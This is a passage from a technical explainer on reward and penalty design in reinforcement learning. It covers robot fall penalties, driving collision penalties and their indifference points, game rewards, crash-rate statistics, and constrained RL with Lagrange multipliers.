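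The fall accounts for about three quarters of the total. The robot earned only 0.47 per episode from the tracking terms and lost 1.8 to small penalties for wobbling, jerky actions, sliding feet and so on. Excluding the fall term, it lost about 0.022 per step.

As with the robot on the ledge, that steady loss is a reason to end the episode. If the H1 stayed upright forever at that rate, its discounted loss would be about 2.2. Falling immediately gives a loss of 4, so staying upright is better. If the fall weight were below about 108, falling as quickly as possible would be the best option. At this stage of training, the large fall penalty mainly serves to outweigh the accumulated small penalties.

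Later on, the fall penalty can instead discourage walking. Suppose the H1 receives a command to walk straight ahead at 0.625 metres per second. The velocity term is $e^{-(e_v/0.5)^2}$, where $e_v$ is the speed error, so a robot that stands still gets 0.21 for velocity and 1 for not turning, which is 60% of the maximum. Leaving out the small penalties, walking earns more reward than standing only if the robot can go more than about eight seconds between falls. Without the fall penalty, the threshold would be three seconds.

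*A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a robot that kept its balance but stayed where it was when told to walk at 0.625 metres per second. It had been trained with Isaac Lab's example method. After the researchers added rewards based on a planned gait, it walked at the commanded speed. They did not vary the fall penalty, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the penalty had caused the robot to stand still.

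### Humanoids without a fall penalty

Unitree's reward function for its smaller G1 humanoid has no fall penalty. The *Parameter Tuning Guide*, a third-party guide to Unitree's code, lists reward weights of 1 for following the commanded velocity, 0.5 for following the commanded turning rate, 0.5 for an alternating gait, 1 for lifting the feet and 0.15 for being alive. If each term peaks at 1 before weighting, the maximum reward per step is 3.15. An episode ends when the body drops below 0.2 metres or tilts more than 46 degrees.

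Losing the reward from the rest of the episode is therefore what deters falling. At a discount factor of 0.99, that loss equals the reward from up to 100 steps of perfect walking. For the H1, the total loss is up to 200 steps' worth, half of it from the penalty. The alive bonus adds little because it is less than 5% of the maximum reward per step.

The G1 also has 14 penalties, several of which get steeper as the robot approaches a fall. The tilt penalty has a weight of −5, which Isaac Lab's standard version multiplies by the squared sine of the tilt angle. The penalty is 0.15 at 10 degrees, enough to cancel the alive bonus, and 2.6 per step at the 46-degree cut-off. The height penalty has a weight of −10 on the squared distance from 0.78 metres and reaches 3.4 at the lower cut-off. A G1 that is toppling over therefore receives large penalties well before the episode ends, whereas the H1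 receives much of its penalty for falling in a single step.

Weights like these are hard to compare by eye because each multiplies a different physical quantity. In the G1 recipe, the weight for abrupt changes in the policy's output (−0.05) is 200,000 times larger in magnitude than the weight for joint acceleration (−0.00000025), but the two penalties can be almost the same size. If all 29 joints accelerate at 100 radians per second squared, the squares sum to 290,000 and the acceleration penalty is 0.07 per step. If each of the 29 outputs changes by 0.2, the squares sum to 1.16 and the penalty is 0.06.

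The remaining penalties mostly protect hardware. Joint limits have a weight of −5, so overshooting a soft limit by 0.1 radians incurs a penalty of 0.5 per step. The *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a humanoid with the same number of joints, doubles the weights for joint limits and for changes in action. Its weight for unwanted contact is only −0.1, compared with −1 for the G1. HoloMotion-2 also trains partly inside a world model, a network that predicts how the robot will move. The contact penalty doesn't apply there, so a policy could bump an arm against the floor without being penalized.

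Some reward terms compensate for the simulator more than they describe what the designer wants. *UniLab* (2026) trains the same robots in two physics engines, with a different reward table for each. The table for one engine includes an extra orientation penalty for a wheeled quadruped and, for the G1 on flat ground, extra penalties for moving too slowly and for keeping both feet down. Copying a reward table from one simulator to another can therefore change what the robot learns.

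The definition of a fall also varies. In the H1 log, episodes end when the robot's body touches something. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) penalizes termination and ends episodes for joystick-controlled robots when they turn upside down. A quadruped that drops onto its belly would end the episode under the first rule but not the second, so identical fall weights can apply to different events.

### A large number that does very little

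*Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025), which trains a humanoid to copy movements from videos, has the largest raw fall penalty among these recipes. The paper's table lists a penalty of 500 for a failure, described there as a "harsh penalty", and a reward of 300 for every step the robot stays alive.

If both weights are scaled the same way, the penalty equals less than two steps of survival. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive indefinitely is worth 30,000, so the penalty increases the loss from failing by under 2%. Removing it would probably have little effect, because the alive reward provides almost all the incentive to avoid failing. That suits a task where the robot has to follow a reference movement to the end.

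That recipe also phases in its smoothness penalties. The weight for abrupt changes in action rises from 0.2 to 8, and an extra penalty on ankle actions rises from 0 to 4. The robot can therefore move jerkily while it learns to follow the movement, but by the end it has to follow it in a way that real motors can reproduce.

### Making the penalty independent of the reward scale

In *AGILE*, an NVIDIA training workflow built on Isaac Lab, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid tuning the fall penalty for each task. They call a robot "suicidal" when it learns to fall early to avoid further penalties, which brings the average episode length close to zero. A larger penalty fixes this only for a while, because the penalty has to be worse than the value of continuing from every state in which the robot might fall, and those values shift throughout training.

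Their alternative adds the critic's estimate of the future back into the final reward:

$$\hat r_T \leftarrow \hat r_T + \gamma V(x_T) - \sigma$$

Here $x_T$ is the state in which the robot fell and $\sigma$ is 5. The middle term cancels the effect of ending the episode, much as truncation did for Pronovost and colleagues' emergency stops. The last term makes falling worse by a fixed amount. Reaching a goal gets +5 instead of −5, and running out of time gets 0.

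Zhao and colleagues first rescale rewards so that returns have a standard deviation of about 1. A penalty of 5 then makes a fall about five standard deviations worse than carrying on, whatever the original reward weights were. They tested the method on a Booster T1 humanoid learning to stand up, with five training runs for each version. More episodes reached the time limit than with a hand-tuned penalty, and the runs differed much less from one another. The same value worked for all their tasks.

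The paper acknowledges a weakness in this approach. The critic has to estimate the value of a fallen robot's future, which the robot never experiences because the episode ends. If the critic assigns the fallen state the same low value as the states just before it, each update subtracts another 5, and the total approaches $5/(1-0.99) = 500$. Zhao and colleagues recommend reducing $\sigma$ if the critic's errors grow.

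They also had some success making early falls rarer without changing the penalties. They used a virtual harness of simulated forces, which holds the robot up and fades away over the first 2,000 rounds of training. In five runs on the G1, rewards stopped being negative sooner with the harness and ended higher. The harness addresses the problem in the H1 log, where a robot that can't yet stand collects almost nothing except penalties.

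Smoothness penalties mattered most on the physical robot. Zhao and colleagues trained a dancing policy with and without a penalty for sharp changes in output when the observations barely change. Both policies worked on a real G1, but the one trained without the penalty made the motors oscillate audibly at high frequency. Simulated motors tolerate such oscillations, so a policy's score in the simulator may not reflect them.

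### A racing drone

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes the reward used to train Swift, the drone that beat three human champions in races held in June 2022. Swift received 1 for each metre of progress towards the next gate, a small bonus for keeping the gate in view, and small penalties for fast rotation and abrupt commands. The penalty for hitting a gate or the ground was 5, equal in size to the reward for five metres of progress.

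At 20 metres per second, Swift's policy acted 100 times per second and earned a reward of 0.2 per step. The crash penalty of 5 equalled 25 steps of reward, or a quarter of a second of flight. A crash also ended the run, which at a discount factor of 0.99 could forfeit another 20 in discounted future reward. Four fifths of the deterrent therefore came from losing the rest of the race. This balance is reasonable for racing, because a drone that never risks touching a gate is too slow to win.

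### Games

A game's score isn't always a convenient reward. DeepMind's DQN program learned 49 Atari games from screen images, and the games' scores ranged from single points to thousands. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so they could use one learning rate for all the games. They acknowledged that the program could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

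Clipping of this kind changes which behaviour is best. In the safe-or-risky example, the safe action averages 1 after clipping and the risky action 0.9, so the learner chooses the safe action. It would make the same choice if the penalty for failure were only 1, even though the risky action would then average 9.45 before clipping. Clipping makes the learner insensitive to the size of the penalty, and whether it then takes too much risk or too little depends on the game.

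In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but reward clipping reduces both to 1. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) removed the clipping and had the critic rescale its own targets instead. Their program learned to chase ghosts. Scores on the other Atari games improved in some cases and fell in others.

Many Atari games never subtract points, so losing a life has no direct penalty. DQN's training treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode, which cut off any later rewards. Like the G1, the program learned to stay alive to avoid losing those rewards.

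Silver and colleagues (2018) trained AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They wanted one method for all three games that didn't rely on human judgements about the worth of a captured piece. The −1 is a convention. Scores of 1, ½ and 0 would rank every strategy identically, because each game has only one reward, given at the end. The value of a draw relative to a win and a loss does affect the ranking. With a draw halfway between them, a line of play that wins 55% of the time and loses 45% is better than a certain draw. A team that needed only a draw to win a tournament would want a higher value for a draw.

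OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game *Dota 2* in 2019. Games were far too long for training to rely on the final result alone. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports a reward of 5 for winning and −1 when a character died. Each piece of gold earned a reward of 0.006, so a death cancelled the reward for about 167 gold. Destroying an enemy tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5, depending on position, and destroying a barracks earned 6.

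Losing a building had no separate penalty. The system subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each player's, so anything that earned reward for one side reduced it for the other. This also stopped the two teams from raising their scores together, for example by collecting gold without fighting. A negative weight in a reward table doesn't always mark something the designer wants to prevent. Killing an enemy character carried a weight of −0.6 because the kill already earned a large reward through gold and experience, and the designers wanted to bring the total down to a sensible level.

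OpenAI tested these extra terms in an earlier one-against-one version of the game, where they mainly sped up training. With rewards only for wins and losses, training took about ten times as long and reached a semi-professional level, below that of OpenAI's best program.

MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks based on the game *NetHack*, does not penalize death by default. The player receives 1 for reaching the staircase and 0 for dying, according to MiniHack's *Reward Function*. The only standard penalty is 0.01 for a move that doesn't advance the game clock, such as walking into a wall. A hundred such moves cancel the reward for success, so an agent can be penalized more for walking into walls than for dying.

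A player that dies still loses its chance of the final reward, but taking a large risk can be worthwhile. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 steps and the safe route takes 40. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut is better as long as its chance of death is below 18%. If the designer uses MiniHack's death setting to impose a penalty of 1, and death comes at the end of the shortcut, the threshold drops to 9%. The 18% threshold may be fine for an exploration benchmark, because a player trained to avoid death tends to explore less.

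### Raw penalties and their ratios

The table gives the ratio of each penalty to the reward for a good step, or to the reward for winning in games that give most of their reward at the end. The ratios leave out the future reward lost after a failure. For the robots and the drone, this loss can equal the reward for up to 100 good steps at a discount factor of 0.99.

| System and event | Raw penalty | Reward for comparison | Ratio |
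| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1 humanoid, fall | 200 | 2 per step | 100 |
| Swift drone, crash | 5 | 0.2 per step at 20 m/s | 25 |
| Video-imitating humanoid, failure | 500 | 300 per step | 1.7 |
| G1 humanoid, fall | 0 | 3.15 per step | 0 |
| AlphaZero, loss | 1 | 1 for a win | 1 |
| OpenAI Five, death of a character | 1 | 5 for a win | 0.2 |
| MiniHack, wasted move | 0.01 | 1 for success | 0.01 |
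| MiniHack, death | 0 | 1 for success | 0 |

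## Collision penalties in autonomous driving

Reward functions for simulated cars usually combine a penalty for crashing with rewards for speed, progress or arrival. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2021) examines how these terms compare in published research. It covers 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that the team had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studies ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the team wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

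### The indifference test

The audit's simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return. In the tenth paper's task, collisions were apparently impossible. One of the seven came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be judged by road-safety standards.

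Most of the seven failed because a moving car collects reward many times a second. The CIRL system received its speed in km/h as a reward every tenth of a second and lost 100 for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h, it earned that back in less than two tenths of a second. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, came with a reward of 1 per metre of progress and, according to Knox and colleagues, subtracted 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage.

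For the two reward functions that passed, the audit calculated how much crash risk would make driving and parking equally good:

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the undiscounted return of each kind of trip, and $p$ is the proportion of trips that succeed. This is the earlier break-even calculation with the penalty known and the probability unknown. Solving for $p$ gives the *indifference point*:

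$$p = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

One of the two papers trained a car to cross an intersection. The reward was -0.01 for each 0.2-second step, -10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side.

| Trip | Calculation | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parked until the 20-second limit | −0.01 × 100 | −1 |
| Successful crossing in 4 seconds | −0.01 × 20 + 1 | 0.8 |
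| Crash halfway across | −0.01 × 10 − 10 | −10.1 |

The indifference point is a success rate of 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which means about five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so the car covers about 110 metres per crash. Any policy that drives farther than that between crashes earns a higher average return than staying parked.

Some of this leniency comes from the time penalty, because the parked car loses 1 by waiting. If waiting carried no penalty, the break-even rate would be about 13 successful crossings per crash, which is still far too many crashes for a real road.

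LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, had the strictest of the nine reward functions, with an indifference point of one crash per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US crash about 2,000 times less often than that, so all nine reward functions set a lower safety standard than those drivers meet.

The test measures how much risk a reward function tolerates, which can differ greatly from how often a trained car crashes. If careful driving loses little reward, even a small penalty is enough to encourage it. The future rewards lost in a crash also deter crashes. At 60 km/h and CIRL's discount factor of 0.9, they are worth up to 600, six times the penalty for hitting a vehicle. The indifference point matters most when the only way to be safe is to give up the trip, for example in thick fog or when the policy isn't good enough to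 drive.

### The car that refuses to move

One argument for small collision penalties is that large ones can lead an agent early in training into the inaction trap described earlier. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a similar problem with its route penalty, which subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the car is more than two metres from its route. The paper warns that if this penalty is excessive, the car tends to wait for the episode to run out.

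Knox and colleagues accept that a car can get stuck in this way, but they don't think the final objective should be lenient. Whether a penalty stops the car from moving depends on how well it currently drives, so a penalty small enough to keep a beginner moving will be too small for a competent driver. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or using a penalty curriculum that ends at the level of risk people would accept on a real road. They didn't test this, and listed a demonstration as future work.

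Choosing the final value is still difficult. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer can add them up without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $10, a death offsets 1.16 million trips. Most collisions kill nobody and should cost far less, but a penalty of ten times the reward for arriving is small by comparison.

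### What CARLA studies reward

Collision penalties are common but far from universal. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed about 100 studies that used CARLA. Their lists of papers give these totals:

| Reward term | Studies, out of about 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Collision | 72 |
| Speed control | 59 |
| Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
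| Alignment with the road | 31 |
| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Steering cost | 21 |
| Traffic violations | 7 |

More studies reward staying near the lane centre than reaching the destination. Knox and colleagues criticised this practice of rewarding a method of driving instead of its outcome. They found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. One example was a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight shaped reward functions they studied in detail came with a separate statement of the true objective.

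The review lists 58 studies that end the episode after a collision. Its tables show no separate collision term for about ten of these, so the main deterrent is the loss of future rewards, as with the G1 humanoid. Eleven studies end the episode if the car stays still for too long, which prevents it from waiting until time runs out.

These totals show which terms researchers use but not how heavily they weight them, and the weights can reverse the conclusion. The 2022 reward function described above subtracts 200 for a collision, twenty times the penalty of 10 in the intersection task. But it also adds the car's speed in metres per second on every step. At the desired speed of 8 m/s, this offsets the collision penalty in about 25 steps, which is 2.5 seconds and 20 metres of driving with CARLA's usual step of 0.1 seconds. A car that crashes after any longer drive therefore scores higher than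 one that stays parked, whereas the intersection task's reward function scores the parked car higher despite its smaller penalty.

A fixed penalty is the same for a bump in a car park as for a high-speed crash. LeTS-Drive instead used a penalty of $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. This is roughly proportional to kinetic energy, so a crash at 20 m/s is penalised about 16 times as heavily as one at 5 m/s. Scaling the penalty with speed makes braking worthwhile even when the car can no longer avoid the collision. With a fixed penalty, braking at that point gains nothing, and any comfort penalty makes it a net loss.

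### Gigaflow's rewards

Gigaflow is a simulator for training driving policies through *self-play*, in which copies of one policy provide the traffic for one another. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* to simulate 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The run used no recordings of human drivers and cost roughly $8,000, at their estimate of about $5 per million km.

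Every simulated driver gets its own randomly chosen reward weights at the start of an episode. The network receives these weights as an input, so a single policy learns a range of driving styles, from reckless to cautious. These are the main terms, with the weights the team chose for its long safety test:

| Event | Training weight | Safety test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | +1 | +1 |
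| Collision at speed $v$, in m/s | −(0 to 3) − 0.1$v$ | −3 − 0.1$v$ |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) | −3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) | −1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per step | −(0 to 0.1) | −0.05 |
| Reversing, per second | −(0.00025 to 0.0075) | −0.005 |
| Moving forwards faster than 2.5 m/s, per second | up to +0.0025 | up to +0.0025 |

Smaller terms cover lane position, driving direction and time spent moving. The collision penalty depends only weakly on speed compared with LeTS-Drive's. In the safety-test setting, it rises from 3.5 at 5 m/s to 5 at 20 m/s.

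The indifference test gives a lenient result even for the most cautious drivers. If we ignore the small terms, a parked car receives a reward of 0, a car that reaches its only goal receives 1, and a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 4. Driving therefore has a higher average return than parking if the car completes more than four trips per crash. For 1 km trips, the indifference point is one crash per 4.5 km.

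Rewarding intermediate waypoints further lowers the success rate a car needs to match the reward for staying parked. With three waypoints, a successful trip earns 4, while a crash after the second waypoint totals −2. A car that crashes at that point on two of every three trips and completes the third therefore does as well as a parked car.

In the safety test, though, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. That is over 600,000 times the indifference point for single-goal trips. The policy had learned to complete its trips without crashing, so it rarely had to choose between driving dangerously and not driving.

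The everyday choices of Gigaflow's policy involve smaller trade-offs, such as taking a risk to save time. The discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so reaching a nearby goal ten seconds sooner is worth about 0.03. A crash at 10 m/s carries a penalty of 4 and forfeits the goal reward, for a total loss of about 5. At these weights, saving ten seconds justifies a crash risk of up to about 0.7%, which few passengers would accept.

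Comfort can also outweigh safety. Braking above the comfort limit for two seconds, or about seven training steps, incurs a penalty of 0.35. Since a crash incurs a loss of 5, braking this hard is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by at least seven percentage points. A skilled driver can usually avoid this trade-off by slowing down earlier, but when it can't, the reward function offers little protection against a crash.

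Discounting creates a similar problem at traffic lights. Waiting 60 seconds for a green light reduces the value of a nearby goal by about 18%, so a driver whose penalty for running the light is below 0.18 does better by running it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds during training to keep the policy from learning to run them. The trained policy still handled longer red lights in outside benchmarks.

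### How a small penalty produced so few crashes

The amount of training seems to have mattered more than the size of the penalty. In one test, several lanes of traffic had to merge into one around an obstruction. After 10 billion simulated steps, cars in the leftmost lane still sometimes failed. After 100 billion, or about 90 million km, every car succeeded. Some other skills took the full trillion steps.

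Most of that driving was uneventful, so the critic predicted its return accurately and the advantages were close to zero. Gigaflow discarded any step whose absolute advantage was less than 1% of a running estimate of the largest absolute advantage. This removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled the training speed. In a shorter comparison, a policy trained without the filter scored substantially lower on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time. The filter concentrates training on surprising events, including crashes and near misses, without increasing the collision penalty.

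The traffic was also unpredictable by design. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes couldn't see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random. Drivers couldn't see one another's reward weights, so a careful driver couldn't be sure whether the next car would stop at a red light.

The safety test was easier than training. Each simulation had 50 cars instead of up to 150, with normal traffic lights and no random errors in the cars' movements. Every driver used the cautious weights and made decisions 15 times a second, compared with about three in training. Each car also treated the others as 10 cm larger on each side, which added a safety margin.

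Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and a rate of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Gigaflow's figure is about 3.6 times the first and 120 times the second, so the result depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. Neither comparison shows that the policy would be safer than people on a real road, because the simulation largely left out the problem of recognising objects from cameras and other sensors, and the other drivers were all cautious copies of the same policy.

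### Traffic that behaves differently

A policy can have a low crash rate in self-play because it has learned what its own copies will do. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested this with policies trained for up to 100 billion steps in another fast simulator, PufferDrive. Each policy drove among its own copies and then among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for following a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead.

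The policy trained with a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself. Among the rule-based cars, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher and didn't improve steadily with more training. Adding rewards for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

The policy's overall benchmark score, which also counts progress and driving quality, fell from 59 out of 100 among copies of itself to 45 among rule-based cars and 37 among cars replaying recordings of human drivers. The test with recordings is partly artificial because the recorded cars can't react to the policy. But the score also fell among the rule-based cars, which do react and are among the more predictable drivers a car could meet.

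The study didn't test Gigaflow's policy, which had about ten times more training, in much more varied traffic. Results from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, suggest that the extra variety helped. The surrounding cars in nuPlan also follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Gigaflow's policy scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 91.5 for Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy. However, a rule-based planner that can't change lanes scored 97.9, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't require much skill at negotiating with other drivers.

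Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy with adjustable reward weights, as Gigaflow does, and compared aggressive, normal and cautious settings. The aggressive setting crashed most often. The cautious setting crashed about as rarely as the normal one but gave a less comfortable ride, because its low speed limit and large following distance made it slow down often.

Their best planner let the rule-based planner drive by default and handed control to the learned policy only when every rule-based option scored zero, meaning that each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. In the difficult scenarios with rule-based traffic, this raised the score from 45 to 57.

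### How to judge a low crash rate

A test with no crashes doesn't show that the crash rate is zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$. For 10,000 scenarios without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, or one failure in about 3,300 scenarios.

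Scenario length matters as much as the number of scenarios. If each one covers 100 metres, 10,000 of them total 1,000 km, and the bound allows one crash every 333 km. That's about six times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues' estimate for the drunk teenager. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes no more often than the US average of once per 829,000 km would take about 2.5 million km without a crash.

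Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. They reviewed each collision and blamed none on the policy. Nine came from sensor noise or invalid starting positions, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car, and two followed traffic-light violations by other drivers. Even if all 15 judgements are right, the bound allows an at-fault rate of up to 0.27% per scenario. Each scenario was under 100 metres long, so a benchmark this short cannot rule out an at-fault crash every 37 km.

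The bound is higher when failures occur, and with five failures in $n$ trials the 95% upper limit is about $10.5/n$. Gigaflow's policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenarios based on Waymo's driving data, and the team judged five of the collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. The upper limit for such collisions is therefore about 0.024% per scenario. The observed rate is one at-fault collision per 20 hours of driving, while the policy averaged 17.5 years between incidents in its own simulator. Some of this gap reflects harder driving, because the Waymo recordings contain many complicated interactions. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that a crash rate measured in one simulator will hold in another.

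The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the car will drive. Fifty cars on the same map share a policy and react to one another, so their kilometres aren't fully independent. Scenarios used to tune the system are also weak evidence, because the designers may have adjusted the system to pass them. Gigaflow can simulate 7.2 million km in an hour of training, but realistic traffic is much harder to produce than distance.

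At very low crash rates, faults in the simulator can also dominate the results. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that when rare bugs were present, they accounted for most of the remaining failures. Some cars had apparently left the road because the digital map had gaps less than a millimetre wide. The team watched videos of failures and repeatedly fixed the simulator, which makes its final figure more credible. Anyone reviewing a low crash rate should therefore ask how the developers classified each failure and whether they looked for missed crashes as carefully as for false alarms.

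California requires companies testing autonomous cars on public roads to report collisions and *disengagements*, which occur when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that readers need to consider the two figures together, because a cautious safety driver can prevent collisions by taking over more often. Outsiders can't tell from either figure what collision penalty the company used, or even whether it trained the car with reinforcement learning. They can use the mileage to bound the crash rate, but they would need the reward function to calculate an indifference point.

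## Setting a limit on harm and letting the algorithm find the penalty

A researcher who sets a collision penalty for a self-driving car has to guess how the learned policy will trade collisions against speed, comfort and reaching the destination. It is often easier to state a tolerable collision rate. In constrained reinforcement learning, the researcher sets that rate as a limit, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the policy stays within it.

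### The constrained problem

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or constrained MDP, is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a second signal. Each step produces a reward and also a *cost*, a number that measures harm and is never negative. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for its average total cost per episode. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

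where $d$ is the budget. A task can have several costs, each with its own budget. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, built five simulated power-grid tasks of this kind. The one about a data centre's private grid counts power imbalance, overheated servers and unfinished computing jobs separately. The simplest cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, which makes the budget a failure rate.

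Most definitions discount costs the same way as rewards, which designers can easily overlook. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so the budget barely restricts late collisions.

To solve the problem, the algorithm folds the limit into the objective using a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

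This expression is called the Lagrangian. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough penalty weight makes its score arbitrarily low. If it is under the limit, its score is lowest when the weight is zero, and that score is just its return. So if we score each policy at the weight that lowers its score most, the policy with the highest score is the best one within the limit.

The safe-or-risky example becomes a constrained MDP if failure gives 0 reward and incurs 1 unit of cost, with a budget of 0.01 failures per episode. A policy that takes the risky action with probability $q$ has an average return of $3 + 6.5q$ and an average cost of $0.05q$. The return rises with $q$, so the best policy uses the whole budget. It takes the risky action 20% of the time and earns 4.3 on average.

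The Lagrangian is $3 + 6.5q - \lambda(0.05q - 0.01)$. Its slope in $q$ is $6.5 - 0.05\lambda$, which is zero at $\lambda = 130$, the break-even penalty found earlier. The multiplier is also the return given up for each failure the limit prevents. Doubling the budget to 0.02 would let $q$ rise to 0.4 and add 1.3 to the return, or 130 per extra failure.

Every mixture of the two actions scores the same at 130, so the algorithm has to raise and lower the penalty to steer towards the 20% policy.

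### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier to PPO. Suppose the learner takes the risky action half the time, and the multiplier and its step size are both 100. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The learner plays 1,000 episodes. It takes the risky action in about 500 of them and fails in about 25, for an average cost of 0.025.
2. The algorithm fits two critics. The reward critic predicts a return of 6.25, and the cost critic predicts a cost of 0.025.
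3. It computes a reward advantage $A_R$ and a cost advantage $A_C$ for each action, then combines them as $A_R - \lambda A_C$. For the risky action, this is $3.25 - 100 \times 0.025 = 0.75$. For the safe action, it is −0.75.
4. PPO updates the policy with the combined advantages, so the risky action becomes more likely. With the common clipping setting of 0.2, the incentive to change stops once its probability reaches about 0.6.
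5. The multiplier changes by the step size times the excess cost, and never goes below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

The excess is 0.015, so the multiplier rises to 101.5. The next round repeats the process at the higher price.

Some implementations update the multiplier before the policy. Many also divide the combined advantage by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge policy updates.

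Normalisation matters more when reading a training log. If the program separately rescales reward and cost advantages to a standard deviation of 1, the two actions in this batch tie at a multiplier of about 5.6 instead of 130. That figure changes as the policy changes, so a logged multiplier is the reward deducted per failure only if the program keeps both signals in their original units. Language-model training also uses this loop, for example in Safe RLHF.

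### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose first that the policy adapts fully each time the multiplier changes. When the multiplier is below 130, the policy always takes the risk and its failure rate is 0.04 above the limit; when the multiplier is above 130, the policy never takes the risk and its failure rate is 0.01 below the limit. The multiplier therefore rises by $0.04\alpha$ after each risky policy and falls by $0.01\alpha$ after each safe one. Over a long run, there are four safe policies for every risky one, so the average failure rate is exactly 1%.

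Each of those policies fails either 5% of the time or never, so none has a failure rate of 1%. A designer who saves the last policy could get either kind, depending on where the cycle was when training stopped. The saved policy needs its own test, because an average over training that meets the budget doesn't show that this policy does.

Real policies change gradually, which smooths the jumps but adds a delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the result with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. It rises as long as the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit and takes time to come down again.

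The running example shows the worst case. If $q$ follows the slope of the Lagrangian at rate $\eta$, the two updates combine into

$$\ddot q = -0.0025\,\eta\alpha\,(q - 0.2)$$

where each dot means a rate of change over training. This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, centred on the correct policy. The weight swings past the centre forever. In general, the curvature of the return and the cost provides some friction, but here both are straight lines in $q$.

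A smaller step size makes the swings slower and leaves the policy over budget for longer at the start. With a step size of 1, the multiplier needs 3,250 updates to rise from zero to 130, and the policy takes the risk throughout. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs for these methods rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

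Small batches also make the multiplier noisier. A policy that fails 1% of the time has no failures in 37% of 100-episode batches. The algorithm lowers the multiplier after each of those batches, even though the policy hasn't become safer.

### Limiting every update

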